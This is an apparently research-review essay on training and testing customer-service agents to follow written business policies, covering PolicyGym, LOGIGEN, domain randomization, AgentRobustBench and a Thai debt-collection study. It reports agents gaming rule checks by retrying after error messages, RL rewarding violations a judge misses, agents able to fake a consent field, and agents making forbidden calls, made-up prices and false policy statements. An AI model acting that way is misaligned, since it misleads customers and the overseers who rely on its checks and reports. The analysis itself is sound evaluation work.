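| Field masking | No writing in the field for sensitive notes |
| Protected flags | No setting the "locked" switch to true |
| Dual approval | Above $1,000, the approval field must have a value |

Shang and colleagues used 698 Agent World Model scenarios to make 6,603 pairs, each with a policy and a planned tool call meant either to break the policy or to comply with it. They then removed the pairs for which no valid call could do what the plan required, which left 5,655. Of these, 2,863 have a planned violation and 2,792 have planned compliance. The tests use 254 other scenarios.

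A language model turns each plan into a customer's request. An agent that hasn't seen the policy proposes a call, and the program runs it on a fresh copy of the database. Agent World Model's tools don't enforce the added rules, so a forbidden transfer goes through like any other. The template's code then determines whether the call broke the rule, and a language model also judges whether it did.

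The code and the language model sometimes disagree, even though the rules are simple. Shang and colleagues released 3,311 labeled calls, including 275 that the code lacked the information to decide. The two disagreed on 191 of the other 3,036, or about 6%. In 180 of these cases, the code found a violation and the model did not. The tests include only cases that the code could decide and whose label a human reviewer had approved.

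Shang and colleagues use PolicyGym to test agents and to train and test guards, but not to train the acting agent. A guard is a separate model that examines each call an agent proposes and can block it before it runs. The same code could in principle supply a reward for training the agent, but that reward would cover only a small part of an ordinary policy document. Every violation in PolicyGym is visible in a single call, and no rule concerns what the agent tells the customer. The rules also vary between businesses more in their names and numbers than in what they require.

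### Following the rules without reading them

In LOGIGEN, an agent can find the rules in the tool descriptions and error messages as well as in the policy document. Each tool's description lists the conditions that the triggers enforce and the changes that they make automatically. When a trigger rejects a call, the agent receives an error with a code, a message, the rule that the call broke and a hint. Zeng and colleagues included this information so that the agent could plan ahead and correct its own mistakes.

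As with the rules that EnvScaler builds into its code, an agent could therefore often comply without opening the policy document. Under the travel portal's rules, an employee who cancels a flight soon after booking gets a full refund, while one who cancels later gets half. The agent has to calculate the amount, and a trigger rejects a wrong one with an error message that contains the correct amount. The agent can therefore enter any number, then retry with the correct one. Similarly, if the agent forgets that a flight needs a manager's approval, the error message includes the value to enter.

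The penalty for rejected calls discourages this trial and error, but it doesn't affect an agent that gets the rules from the tool descriptions. Agents do seem to benefit from such descriptions. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) reports that adding the conditions for using a tool to its documentation raised task success by 0.75 to 11.25 percentage points in its experiments.

An agent that relies on tool descriptions is still reading, so it would adapt if the hotel raised its limit to four and updated the description. Problems arise when a company's tools neither describe nor enforce a rule. At τ-bench's airline, an agent that has learned to wait for an error would cancel tickets against the policy, because the tool would not return an error.

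PolicyGym measures how much a policy document changes an agent's behavior when the tools don't enforce the policy. Shang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to lead to a forbidden call. The agent made such a call in about 99% of episodes without the policy, and in between 13% and 15% with the policy in its input. Forbidden calls succeeded, so the agent could not have learned the rules from tool errors.

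LOGIGEN could be tested similarly by taking the policy document away from a trained agent, as Yao and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and measuring how much its success rate drops in the generated environments. If the rate barely changed, the tool descriptions and errors were enough. Zeng and colleagues don't report such a test. Their agents improved on τ²-bench, where some rules exist only as text, so the agents probably didn't learn to rely entirely on errors. But better tool use could also explain much of the gain.

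To make the agent rely more on the document, the pipeline could keep the triggers while it searches for a solvable task, then remove some of them and their descriptions before training. The agent would have to find those rules in the document, and the comparison with the target state would still catch many violations.

### When the code and the document disagree

Automatic checking also depends on translating the policy into code correctly. The code that Zeng and colleagues print for the travel portal contains at least two errors. One concerns the policy's limit of three active flights per trip. A trigger rejects a new flight once a stored counter reaches three, but none of the printed triggers raises the counter when the agent adds a flight. They recount only when an existing flight changes status. If the Set Designer starts a trip at N−1, with two flights and the counter at two, the counter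 is still at two after the third booking, and the database accepts a fourth.

The other error concerns approvals. The document requires the approver to be a manager or someone of higher rank, but the trigger checks the rank only if the approver field has a value. The database therefore also accepts an approval with that field empty.

LOGIGEN's checks are poorly suited to finding such errors, because the code runs without problems and a model comparing it with the document has to notice that something is missing. A more direct test would try at least one forbidden call for every rule, much as EnvScaler does for its tools. Booking a fourth flight, for example, would have revealed the faulty counter.

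Such an error can also spread to the answer key. Zeng and colleagues regard the target state as free of error because it comes from calls that really ran, but running the calls only guarantees that the target agrees with the code. If the consultant overlooked the limit and booked a fourth flight, the forbidden booking would become part of the answer key, and an agent that followed the document would fail the task.

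Benchmarks written with more care have similar faults. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, examined nine public benchmarks in which the right answer depends on written rules. In the instructions for one income tax benchmark, the taxpayer must enter zero if a certain result is negative. The program that generates the answer key left this step out, which made 27 of 300 answers wrong. For one taxpayer who owed $703, the answer key listed a refund of $387.

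Some errors are hard to notice because the result is still right. In another tax case, a woman can claim an exemption of $2,000 for herself and $2,000 for her father. The program counted the father twice and left out the woman, so the total was still $4,000. Checking only the final answer would miss this error, but the program would give wrong answers for other families. Xiao and Cai also found a scheduling task that required a gap of at most one hour between appointments, but its scoring code allowed 24 hours.

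### Rules that a database cannot enforce

Even a perfect translation covers only part of a policy document. The travel portal has rules of very different kinds:

| Rule in the document | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Only directors and above fly business class | A trigger rejects the booking |
| The refund depends on when the employee cancels | A trigger rejects a wrong amount |
| The agent must not change employee records | No tool can change them |
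| The agent must verify the employee's identity | A trigger checks that the user ID is active, but not who is asking |
| The agent must summarize each change and get a "yes" | Nothing |
| The agent must make one tool call at a time | Nothing in the database |
| The agent must not invent policies or prices | Nothing, unless a false value reaches a record |
| The agent must be patient and professional | Nothing |

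A trigger can compare values, but it can't check whether they are true. The portal measures time in numbered steps, and the agent enters the step at which an employee cancels. If the agent enters an earlier step, the trigger will accept a full refund that the employee shouldn't get, though the comparison with the target state would catch the wrong amount at the end. A false record of a customer's consent would be harder to catch. The designers could add a consent field and a trigger that requires it, but the agent could fill in the field without asking. PolicyGym's rule on dual approval has the same weakness, since its code checks that the approval field has a value, not that a second person approved anything.

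Code can still check some of these rules by reading the conversation instead of the database. It can count the tool calls in each message, or test whether the agent looked up the customer before changing a booking. Rules about the meaning of a message usually need a language model as a judge.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that has a language model extract the rules from an agent's instructions and then check conversations against them. For one airline task in τ²-bench, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order of its steps. On this task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings and earned the full reward. But four times it sent the customer a message together with a tool call, which the policy forbids. It also remarked that the new itinerary made more sense, although the policy bars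 subjective comments.

These violations did little harm, and AgentPex also lowered the score for a questionable reason. The agent hadn't looked up the bookings again after cancelling them, but that step came from a plan that a language model had predicted for the task, not from a rule that Sharma and colleagues quote from the policy. A judge that adds its own requirements would be a poor source of rewards.

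More serious faults are common too. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5 judge conversations from τ-bench that had earned the full reward. Between 27% and 78% of these conversations contained at least one fault, depending on the agent and the domain. When only faultless conversations counted as successes, GPT-5's own success rate as a retail agent fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 68% to 16%. The faults included forbidden actions and false statements about the policy, but also made-up prices and unanswered questions, so not all broke a written rule.

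Cao and colleagues checked all 131 faulty successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. In a random sample of 150 other verdicts, 89% were correct. That may be accurate enough for comparing agents, but it is less reassuring for training. RL would reward an agent for any violation the judge misses, and an agent that makes thousands of attempts has many chances to find one. It is sensible to let code check whatever it can and use a judge only for the rest. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, similarly compares databases and adds other checks for requirements that the records can't show.

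The database can check some of an agent's refusals. If a trigger enforces the rule, the agent can't make a forbidden change and only has to tell the user so. If the rule exists only as text, the change goes through, but the final database will differ from the target. An agent that wrongly refuses a permitted change also misses the target and earns no reward. But comparing databases can't catch an agent that answers a question it should have refused, such as one about a colleague's travel plans, because answering changes no record. Triggers can't catch this either, because LOGIGEN's database engine, SQLite, can run them when records change but not when someone looks records up.

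LOGIGEN probably produces few tasks in which the agent should only refuse, because the client chooses from a menu of achievable goals. Its dense reward would also work badly for such tasks. If the right outcome is to change nothing, the starting database is already the target, so Δ₀ is 0 and the proximity score is 1 at every turn, whatever the agent does. A forbidden change that no trigger blocks would get a dense reward of 0, the same as doing nothing, and only the binary reward at the end would distinguish the two.

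## How does changing the rules between episodes discourage memorization?

An agent that trains under one unchanging policy document earns the same reward whether it reads the refund window or has memorized it. If the window changes between episodes, an agent that has memorized 30 days gives some customers the wrong answer and earns less reward than one that reads the document. How strongly training favors reading depends on which rules change, how often they change and which customers the agent meets.

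### Precedents in robotics and games

The idea comes from robotics, where researchers call it domain randomization. Training in a simulator is faster and safer than training on a real robot, but no simulator matches the real world exactly. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) varied their simulator so widely that the real world might look like one more variation. They trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images, each with random textures, lights and camera positions and up to ten irrelevant objects. Although the textures were unrealistic, the network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, and a robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

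Both the amount and the kind of variation mattered. Accuracy fell markedly with fewer than 1,000 textures. Removing irrelevant objects from the training images raised the average error from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm on real tables that had other objects on them, but barely changed it when the target was alone on the table.

Experiments with video games suggest how much variation an agent might need. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a platform game with levels generated by a program. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The agents that did best were trained on a new level in every episode, about two million in all. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019)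 extended the test to 16 games, together called Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. When the levels always came in the same order, agents mastered the first several but learned almost nothing that helped once the order was random.

These numbers don't apply directly to language models. The game agents were trained from scratch, while a language model can already read a policy document and may need far fewer examples to keep reading it.

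A robot learns to ignore the color of the table because the color doesn't affect where the cube is. A customer-service agent should ignore some changes to its policy document, such as new wording, but has to act on others.

### What can vary in a policy document

The kitchen shop's document could change in at least seven ways:

| What varies | Example | Effect on the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric limit | The refund window changes from 30 to 45 days | Changes it for customers between the two limits |
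| Switch | The shop stops offering store credit | Changes it for late returns |
| Exception | Sale items are not returnable | Changes it for sale items |
| Order of steps | The agent must check identity before looking up an order | Changes the sequence, but often not the final database |
| Wording | "Within 30 days" becomes "no later than day 30" | None |
| Tool and argument names | The refund tool gets a new name | Changes the name in the call, but not the decision |
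| Identifiers | Rule 4 becomes rule 11 | Changes the label, but not the decision |

Changing names and identifiers blocks shortcuts that rely on how the input looks. *Hammer* (2024) replaces the names of tools and arguments with random strings during training, so the model has to choose a tool by its description. For a debt-collection agent that speaks by choosing numbered sentences from an approved list, Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues shuffle and renumber the list for every conversation. The benefit of masking names can be small. In *ToolPRM* (2025), masking names in part of the training data for a model that guides the writing of tool calls raised the average score on a public benchmark from 84.9 to 85.6.

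An agent that can handle any tool name and any wording could still memorize the refund window and assume it is 30 days.

Image moderation offers a clear example of the difference. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, trained models to decide whether an image breaks a written policy. They first shuffled the order and labels of the rules, but they point out that this alone doesn't force the model to change its decision when the policy changes. They therefore added matched pairs, in which the same image appears under one policy that blocks it and another that allows it. A medical education site might allow a nude image, for instance, that a family site would block. Part of the training loss compares the two:

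L_pair = max(0, m − [s(block | x, P⁺) − s(block | x, P⁻)])

Here x is the image, P⁺ is the policy that blocks it, P⁻ is the policy that allows it, s is the model's score for blocking, and m is the required margin. A model that ignores the policy gives the image the same score under both policies and receives the full penalty m.

Song, Xu and colleagues tested the models on 12 held-out policies, using a measure that counts only correct responses to a change of policy on the same image. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.4, up from 0 before training. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 79.0 on policies like those used in training but only 50.5 on the held-out ones. Judging one image is much simpler than handling a customer over several turns, but the results suggest that training can make a model's decisions depend on the written policy.

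Systems that moderate text use similar methods. *CoPE* (2025) turns each original policy into about 15 to 25 versions and labels the same content under each. A version may differ only in removing one group from the list of those protected from hate speech. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses a language model to write additional rules that either keep or reverse the original verdict. The rules that keep it are useful because, if every added rule reversed the verdict, the model being trained could learn to flip its answer whenever it saw one.

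### How far guessing gets an agent

Suppose a customer's case depends on k rules that vary independently, and each rule takes its most common value with probability p. An agent that always assumes the most common values gets all k rules right with probability p^k, while an agent that reads each rule correctly 95% of the time does so with probability 0.95^k.

| Rules that matter (k) | Guessing, p = 0.99 | Guessing, p = 0.8 | Guessing, p = 0.5 | Reading, 95% accurate |
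|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 97% | 51% | 13% | 86% |
| 5 | 95% | 33% | 3% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 11% | 0.1% | 60% |

If the rules hardly vary between episodes, an agent that guesses them from memory does better than one that reads them imperfectly. Shops invented by a language model could easily have this problem. If an agent reads each rule correctly 95% of the time, reading is better only when a guess is right less than 95% of the time, and its relative advantage then grows with each additional rule.

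The calculation overstates the benefit of randomization for two reasons. First, the rules may not vary independently. If a shop that is generous about one thing is generous about everything, an agent can read one rule and guess the rest. Second, most conversations depend on only a few rules, however long the document is. A refund might involve the refund window, store credit and an exception for sale items, so the row for three rules is more realistic than the row for ten.

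### Which customers reveal whether an agent reads

An agent can also have the wrong rule in mind and still do the right thing. Suppose the kitchen shop's refund window is 14, 30 or 60 days with equal probability, and later returns get store credit:

| Day of return | 14-day window | 30-day window | 60-day window | An agent that always assumes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Refund | Refund | Refund | Always right |
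| 20 | Credit | Refund | Refund | Wrong under the 14-day window |
| 40 | Credit | Credit | Refund | Wrong under the 60-day window |
| 70 | Credit | Credit | Credit | Always right |

Returns on days 10 and 70 don't teach the agent to read the window, because the correct decision is the same under every window. If returns are spread evenly over days 1 to 90, an agent that always assumes 30 days makes a mistake in only 17% of episodes, although it assumes the wrong window in two thirds of them. If the developer uses only returns from days 15 to 60, the agent's error rate rises to 33%. Placing records near a limit, as Zeng and colleagues do, also makes informative cases more common.

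Matched pairs of episodes that differ only in the rule raise the error rate further. For the customer who returns a kettle on day 40, the developer could set a 30-day return window in half of the episodes and a 60-day window in the other half. An agent that ignores the stated window would then be wrong half the time, whichever window it assumed.

The same argument applies to SFT. If half of the examples for this customer end in a refund and half in credit, a model that ignores the document does best by giving each a probability of one half, which makes its average loss on that decision log 2, or about 0.69. A model that reads the document can bring the loss close to zero. For the customer on day 10, both models can bring it close to zero.

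In RL with GRPO, all attempts in a group use the same document and the same customer. If the customer asks for a refund on day 10, every attempt that gives one succeeds, whether or not the agent read the refund window, so training doesn't favor reading it. If the customer asks on day 40 and the window is 60 days, the agent succeeds when it reads the window and fails when it assumes 30 days, so training strengthens reading. This requires at least one attempt in the group to succeed.

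### When too few attempts succeed

If the agent almost never applies an unusual rule, RL can strengthen its habit of assuming the usual one. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this by training small language models from scratch on a puzzle game. A key usually opens a chest, though it sometimes jams. In some games the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, the other tool is the better choice.

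When the original training data showed the switch to the hammer in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 RL runs with small groups learned to switch, but none of 90 runs did when the data showed it in at most 1 of 232. In those runs, RL cut the small probability that the models had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed from the expected number of groups with at least one successful switch. If attempts are independent, this is

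E = Σ_g [1 − (1 − w_g)^N],

where N is the number of attempts in a group and w_g is the chance that a single attempt in group g switches and wins. About half of the runs learned the switch when E was 35, one in ten when it was 10, and nine in ten when it was 80. With four to eight times more training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

As a rough example, suppose the kitchen shop's agent applies an unusual refund window in only 2% of attempts. A group of eight attempts then has a 15% chance of containing a success (1 − 0.98⁸), so the developer would need about 235 groups with informative customers to get 35 that contain a success. If only one customer in ten is informative, the developer would need about 2,350 groups in total.

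The real number could be very different. The threshold of 35 shifted with the training method, the largest model had only 85 million parameters, and the puzzle agents had to infer the changed rule from failures instead of reading it. A modern language model would probably apply an unusual refund window far more often than 2% of the time. Encouragingly for rule changes, runs that learned to switch usually did so for all nine rules in the test at once, including rules whose alternative they had rarely or never tried. An agent that learns to look up the refund window might likewise start looking up other rules.

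### Contradictory rules and lost conventions

Randomized rules can contradict each other. If the refund window becomes 60 days but the document still offers only store credit from day 31, a customer on day 40 falls under both rules. The verifier accepts only one answer, so it may penalize an agent that read the document correctly.

Developers can filter out such cases. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025) trained models on constraints that code can check, such as a maximum number of sentences, and kept a list of constraints that must not occur together. The pipeline for *SingGuard* (2026), another moderation model, recomputes the correct label whenever the rules change. If the label still conflicts with the rules, the pipeline discards the example or sends the rule back for revision.

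Rules that are merely strange should do less harm. A 7-day or 200-day refund window is unusual but still gives a clear answer, just as objects in robotics simulations could still be located despite their unrealistic textures. However, *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that engineers usually calibrate a simulator against the real system before randomizing it. The equivalent here would be to vary real companies' policy documents.

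Too much variation might also teach an agent not to rely on common practice, which it needs when the document doesn't cover a case. GPT-4o solved more than half of τ-bench's retail tasks using common practice alone. For now, models seem more likely to rely on it too much. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) reports that leading models often keep to habits from their training when an instruction contradicts them.

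Still, training on explicit constraints can make a model worse in other ways. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, its score on IFEval rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, models trained this way tend to prioritize the constraint over the recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward for the overall quality of the answer.

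Some companies may prefer memorization. Liu and colleagues shortened the input by up to 97.3% by training the document into the weights. A company whose rules rarely change might accept the risk of outdated answers in return for the lower cost of shorter inputs.

### Learning the range instead of the rule

An agent that has seen only refund windows of 14, 30 and 60 days might learn to recognize those three cases and treat a 45-day window as one of them. A large number of different documents can hide this problem. Ten rules with three values each make 59,049 possible documents, but the agent still sees only three refund windows.

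Pyatkin and colleagues tested whether models can apply a familiar constraint with unfamiliar numbers. For a rule such as "at most N sentences", one model was trained with N between 20 and 40 and tested with N between 1 and 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the same range as the test. A model trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well as the model trained only on the test range, and often better.

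This suggests that the model learned the range, but it may instead have had little practice in obeying the limit. Few answers run to more than 20 sentences, so the looser limits may rarely have affected the reward. Similarly, returns on day 10 give no practice in reading the refund window.

Experiments on simpler problems suggest that the number of training tasks can determine whether a model memorizes. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), small transformers, the type of network used in language models, had to solve regression problems from examples in their input. With up to about 64 training tasks, they behaved like a method limited to those tasks, but with more than roughly 2,900, they could solve new ones. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorizing to generalizing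 in several other settings.

How widely the training rules vary matters as well as how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes models trained on part of the space of possible tasks. They generalized to the rest only if that part was large enough. It therefore seems better to draw a refund window from a wide range of whole numbers than to choose among a few typical values. A developer could then test the agent on values from the middle of the range that were held out of training and on values beyond its ends.

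### AgentRobustBench: randomizing tools and inputs

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, applied domain randomization to agents that use tools. They took 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, which fall into four groups:

- **Observation:** typos in the request, or new wording for the request or the tool descriptions.
- **Action:** an extra tool with the same name as the correct one, or a similar tool that doesn't do the job.
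- **Reward:** misleading tool names and descriptions, such as a tool whose name suggests that it is cheap although its description lists a higher cost.
- **Transition:** an error, such as a timeout, in reply to the agent's first tool call.

Across 21 models, accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points when observations changed and usually by 10 to 20 points when actions changed. It fell by an average of about 40 points when rewards changed and 30 when transitions changed. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

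For training, Zhou and colleagues took an existing GRPO recipe for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and replaced all of its roughly 4,000 tasks with altered ones. They used the 16 kinds of observation, action and reward changes and left out tool errors. The table compares the accuracy of the resulting model with that of the original model and of one trained by the same recipe on unaltered tasks:

| Test | Before RL | RL on unaltered tasks | RL on altered tasks |
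|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Observation | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Action | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Reward | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Transition | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Randomization helped most with misleading names and descriptions, made no difference with action changes, and did not lower accuracy on unaltered tasks. A model trained on half altered and half unaltered tasks did about as well overall.

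The gain on tool errors is surprising because neither model saw any in training. RL on unaltered tasks made the model worse at recovering from errors than it was before training, while RL on altered tasks made it better. SFT on unaltered tasks lowered accuracy much further, to about 2%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain from randomization to persistence. The number of failures in which the model stopped without making another tool call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong call rose slightly. The benchmark gives full credit for repeating a call after an authorization error, but a business might not want its customer service agent to persist in that case.

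Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training on one kind of change helps with another. They trained two models on equally large sets of altered tasks. The model trained only on observation and action changes scored 23.0% on the reward test, compared with 18.8% for a model trained on unaltered tasks. The other, whose training also included reward changes, scored 30.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the kind of change being tested, as with the irrelevant objects in the robotics experiment.

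The scores on the reward test warrant some caution. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the agent calls "country_info.capital", the correct tool in the unaltered task. The scorer marks this wrong because the new answer key requires an added tool called "cou_info.cap". If the original tool still works, the user would have received the right answer.

AgentRobustBench contains no policy documents and changes no business rules. Typos, new wording and temporary errors don't change the correct call, so an agent does well if they don't affect its choice. A new refund window requires the agent to choose differently. The reward changes are the closest to a rule change, because the agent has to trust a description over a familiar name, but the description is about a tool, not what a customer is entitled to. Since variation of one kind helped only modestly with another, robustness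 to noisy tools is weak evidence that an agent will follow a changed rule. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues vary business procedures during training, but they didn't train a comparison model on fixed ones.

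## Do agents trained on varied policies follow policies they have never seen?

Varying the rules during training should encourage an agent to read them, but only a test on new rules can show whether it does. In the most direct test so far, Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues trained a small model on 297 generated procedures for debt-collection telephone calls in Thailand, then tested it on four procedures it had not seen. The model followed them far better than it had before training. But there was no comparison model trained on fixed procedures, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from varying them.

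### Debt collection with approved sentences

Under Thai law, a debt collector who reaches anyone other than the debtor may ask only how to contact the debtor, and may not mention the debt. A collector who reaches the debtor must give their own name, the creditor's name and the amount owed. Each creditor adds its own rules, such as how often the agent may ask for payment in one call and which code it must record at the end.

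The agent speaks only by choosing from a numbered list of sentences that the creditor has approved, so it can't threaten anyone if the list contains no threats. But it can still choose a sentence at the wrong time, for example by stating the balance before the person has confirmed their name.

The model has to be small because creditors keep their customers' data on their own machines. The study's hardware is a single chip with 40 GB of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters fits because it takes up about 18 GB, but one with 27 billion would need about 54 GB.

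### One specification with four uses

Each procedure is a single file in a format called FlowSpec. The file divides a call into states, such as checking identity or asking for payment. For each state, it lists what the agent may say, which tools it must call, and which state follows each thing the customer might do. The largest procedure in the tests has 15 states, 7 tools, 57 approved sentences and 35 further constraints, such as the limit on payment requests.

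A program uses this file in four ways:

1. **Instructions.** It turns the states and rules into the text that the agent receives, which serves as the policy document.
2. **Tools.** It creates the tool schemas and the conditions for using each tool. In one example, the agent may look up the account only after the caller has confirmed their name, must do so before stating the balance, and may do so only once per call.
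3. **Training examples.** It picks a series of customer actions, follows the states, and writes down the correct tool calls and sentences at each step. No language model plays the agent.
4. **Tests.** It uses the same states to work out what the agent should have done in a test call.

A new procedure therefore comes with its own training examples and answer key, which makes it easy to test an agent on many procedures. The instructions and tests also can't become inconsistent, as they can when a language model writes a policy document and then translates it into code. But a mistake in the file affects all four uses.

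During generation, the program sends the tool calls to a real backend, so a call that the production system would reject can't enter the training data unnoticed. The program also favors customer actions that earlier conversations have rarely covered, because otherwise most examples might show cooperative customers who pay at once. It then removes conversations that break a machine-checkable constraint.

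### Nine settings that vary

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues started from eight original procedures. Four are for debt collection, and the others are for appointment reminders, delivery notices, telephone surveys and entertainment. A program produced 340 new procedures by changing nine settings:

| Setting | How it varies between procedures |
|---|---|
| Tool names | Drawn from a pool of names for each tool's role |
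| Argument names | Drawn anew |
| Identity check | Comes first with probability 40% |
| Payment requests per call | Limit of 1 (25%), 2 (50%) or 3 (25%) |
| Reading the account | Subject to a condition with probability 35% |
| Callback branch | Missing with probability 30% |
| Answers to common questions | Up to 4 optional topics removed |
| Alternative wordings | Added for 25% to 60% of the agent's steps, and for at least 4 |
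| Extra general-purpose tool | Present with probability 35% |

Some of these settings change only surface details of the procedure, such as tool names. Four others change the rules of the call: the identity check, the limit on payment requests, the condition for reading the account, and the callback branch.

Suppose an agent ignored the text and always assumed the most common value of these four rules. It would expect no early identity check (right in 60% of procedures), a limit of two payment requests (50%), no condition on reading the account (65%) and a callback branch (70%). If the rules vary independently, all four guesses are right in

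0.6 × 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.7 ≈ 0.14,

or about 14% of procedures. This is the p^k argument with a different p for each rule.

Guessing works better than this in a single call, because few calls depend on all four rules. If a customer agrees to pay at the first request, neither the limit on requests nor the callback branch matters. An agent that guesses the other two rules is then right in 39% of procedures (0.6 × 0.65). The four rules also have only 24 possible combinations, so an agent could see each one many times during training. The generator never sets a limit above three, so the agent gets no practice with higher limits. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues didn't try other probabilities or ranges.

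The program also shuffles and renumbers the approved sentences for every conversation, so the agent can't learn a habit such as beginning with sentence 12 without looking at the list. The states refer to each sentence by a label for its purpose, so the numbers can change without altering the procedure.

### Holding out a whole lineage

The 340 procedures are much less varied than one would expect from their number. Three quarters of them have the same number of states as the original they came from. If a developer trained an agent on 339 of them and tested it on the last, the agent would probably have seen several near-copies of the test procedure.

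Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues therefore held out a complete lineage (one original procedure and everything derived from it), which left 297 procedures from seven lineages for training. The program generated 2,637 conversations from these and set aside 5% to monitor training, leaving 2,506, or about eight per procedure.

Spreading the examples over many procedures seems sensible. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), models learned to rewrite strings of text according to written rules. They could apply new rules once they had trained on enough different ones, even with few examples of each. But the rules also had to differ in meaning, and the 297 procedures come from seven lineages, so they may differ less in meaning than one would expect from their number.

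The training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of Qwen3.5-9B. It adjusted a small set of added weights, leaving the original weights unchanged, and took about five hours on one chip.

The tests consist of 43 calls, each with a fixed script for the customer. In 21 calls, the agent follows a debt-collection procedure from the held-out lineage. The other 22 use three procedures that were also absent from training, although training included related procedures. Training also included three other debt-collection lineages, so the held-out lineage does not test a new domain.

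### Results on the unseen procedures

The study separates two kinds of checks. In a documented check, the procedure determines the right answer, such as which tools the agent must call or which code it must record at the end. In a grounded check, the right answer depends on what was said in the conversation, so if the customer promises to pay on Friday, the agent should enter Friday's date.

| Measure | Related lineages, before training | Related lineages, after | Held-out lineage, before training | Held-out lineage, after |
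|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented checks | 53/75 (71%) | 75/75 (100%) | 56/84 (67%) | 78/84 (93%) |
| Required tools (documented) | 42/53 | 53/53 | 45/63 | 60/63 |
| Final code (documented) | 11/22 | 22/22 | 11/21 | 18/21 |
| Grounded checks | 123/127 (97%) | 145/145 (100%) | 117/117 (100%) | 132/132 (100%) |
| Machine-checkable constraints | 95/96 | 96/96 | 125/126 | 126/126 |
| Calls with no failed check | 7/22 | 22/22 | 8/21 | 18/21 |

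On the held-out lineage, the number of fully correct calls rose from 8 to 18 out of 21 after training. Ten calls went from failure to success and none went the other way. If training made no difference, the probability of all ten changes going in the same direction would be about 0.2% (2 × 0.5¹⁰). Repeating a test with the same model changed the result by one call, from 8 to 9 of 21, so that kind of noise is far too small to explain the gain.

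The agent therefore got better at following a procedure from a lineage it had never seen. The size of the benefit is less certain, because a score of 18 out of 21 is compatible with a true success rate from about 65% to 95%. That range covers only new calls under the same procedure. With only one held-out lineage, we can't tell how much the result would differ for another creditor.

### What the agent learned

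Before training, the model understood the customers well and satisfied 220 of the 222 machine-checkable constraints, such as the limit on payment requests. It left out a few required sentences but never said any in the wrong order. Its main faults were skipping required tools and often failing to record the right code at the end of the call.

The model therefore improved mostly at carrying out every step of a procedure. The constraints are more like a refund window, because each sets a limit or condition that the agent must look up, and the model had almost no room to improve on them. It may still not have read them carefully, because an agent can satisfy a ban on repeated look-ups by making few look-ups, and a limit on payment requests matters only if the customer keeps refusing.

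Familiarity with the format, rather than the varied rules, could also explain part of the gain. All eight lineages use the same format, which was probably new to the model. Training could have taught it general habits, such as calling every tool that a state lists and always recording a code before hanging up. These habits would help with any FlowSpec procedure, and the model might have learned them just as well from seven fixed procedures. It still had to find the right tool and code in the new text, but perhaps it could already do that before training.

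Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues acknowledge this gap and don't credit the randomization with the improvement. A control would need the same number of training conversations, all generated from the seven original procedures without changed settings or shuffled sentences. A second control could keep the changed settings without the shuffling, since either could have helped without the other.

A larger model did nearly as well without this training. Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model handled 37 of the 43 calls correctly, compared with 15 for the untrained 9-billion-parameter model and 40 for the trained one. A company that can run the larger model may therefore gain little from training on varied procedures. But the training made the smaller model about as good as the larger one, which helps a creditor whose chip is too small for the larger model.

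The study also leaves out the most common real change, a revision to a procedure the agent already knows. A revision could be harder to follow than a completely new procedure, because the old rule is in the agent's training data and most of the surrounding text is the same. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) tests this kind of change by training a policy into a model's weights and then putting changed rules in the input. The paper's full training method handled the changes better than simpler methods did, but it aimed to make the model memorize the original policy, as with the shortened documents of Liu and colleagues.

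### Eleven defects in the specification

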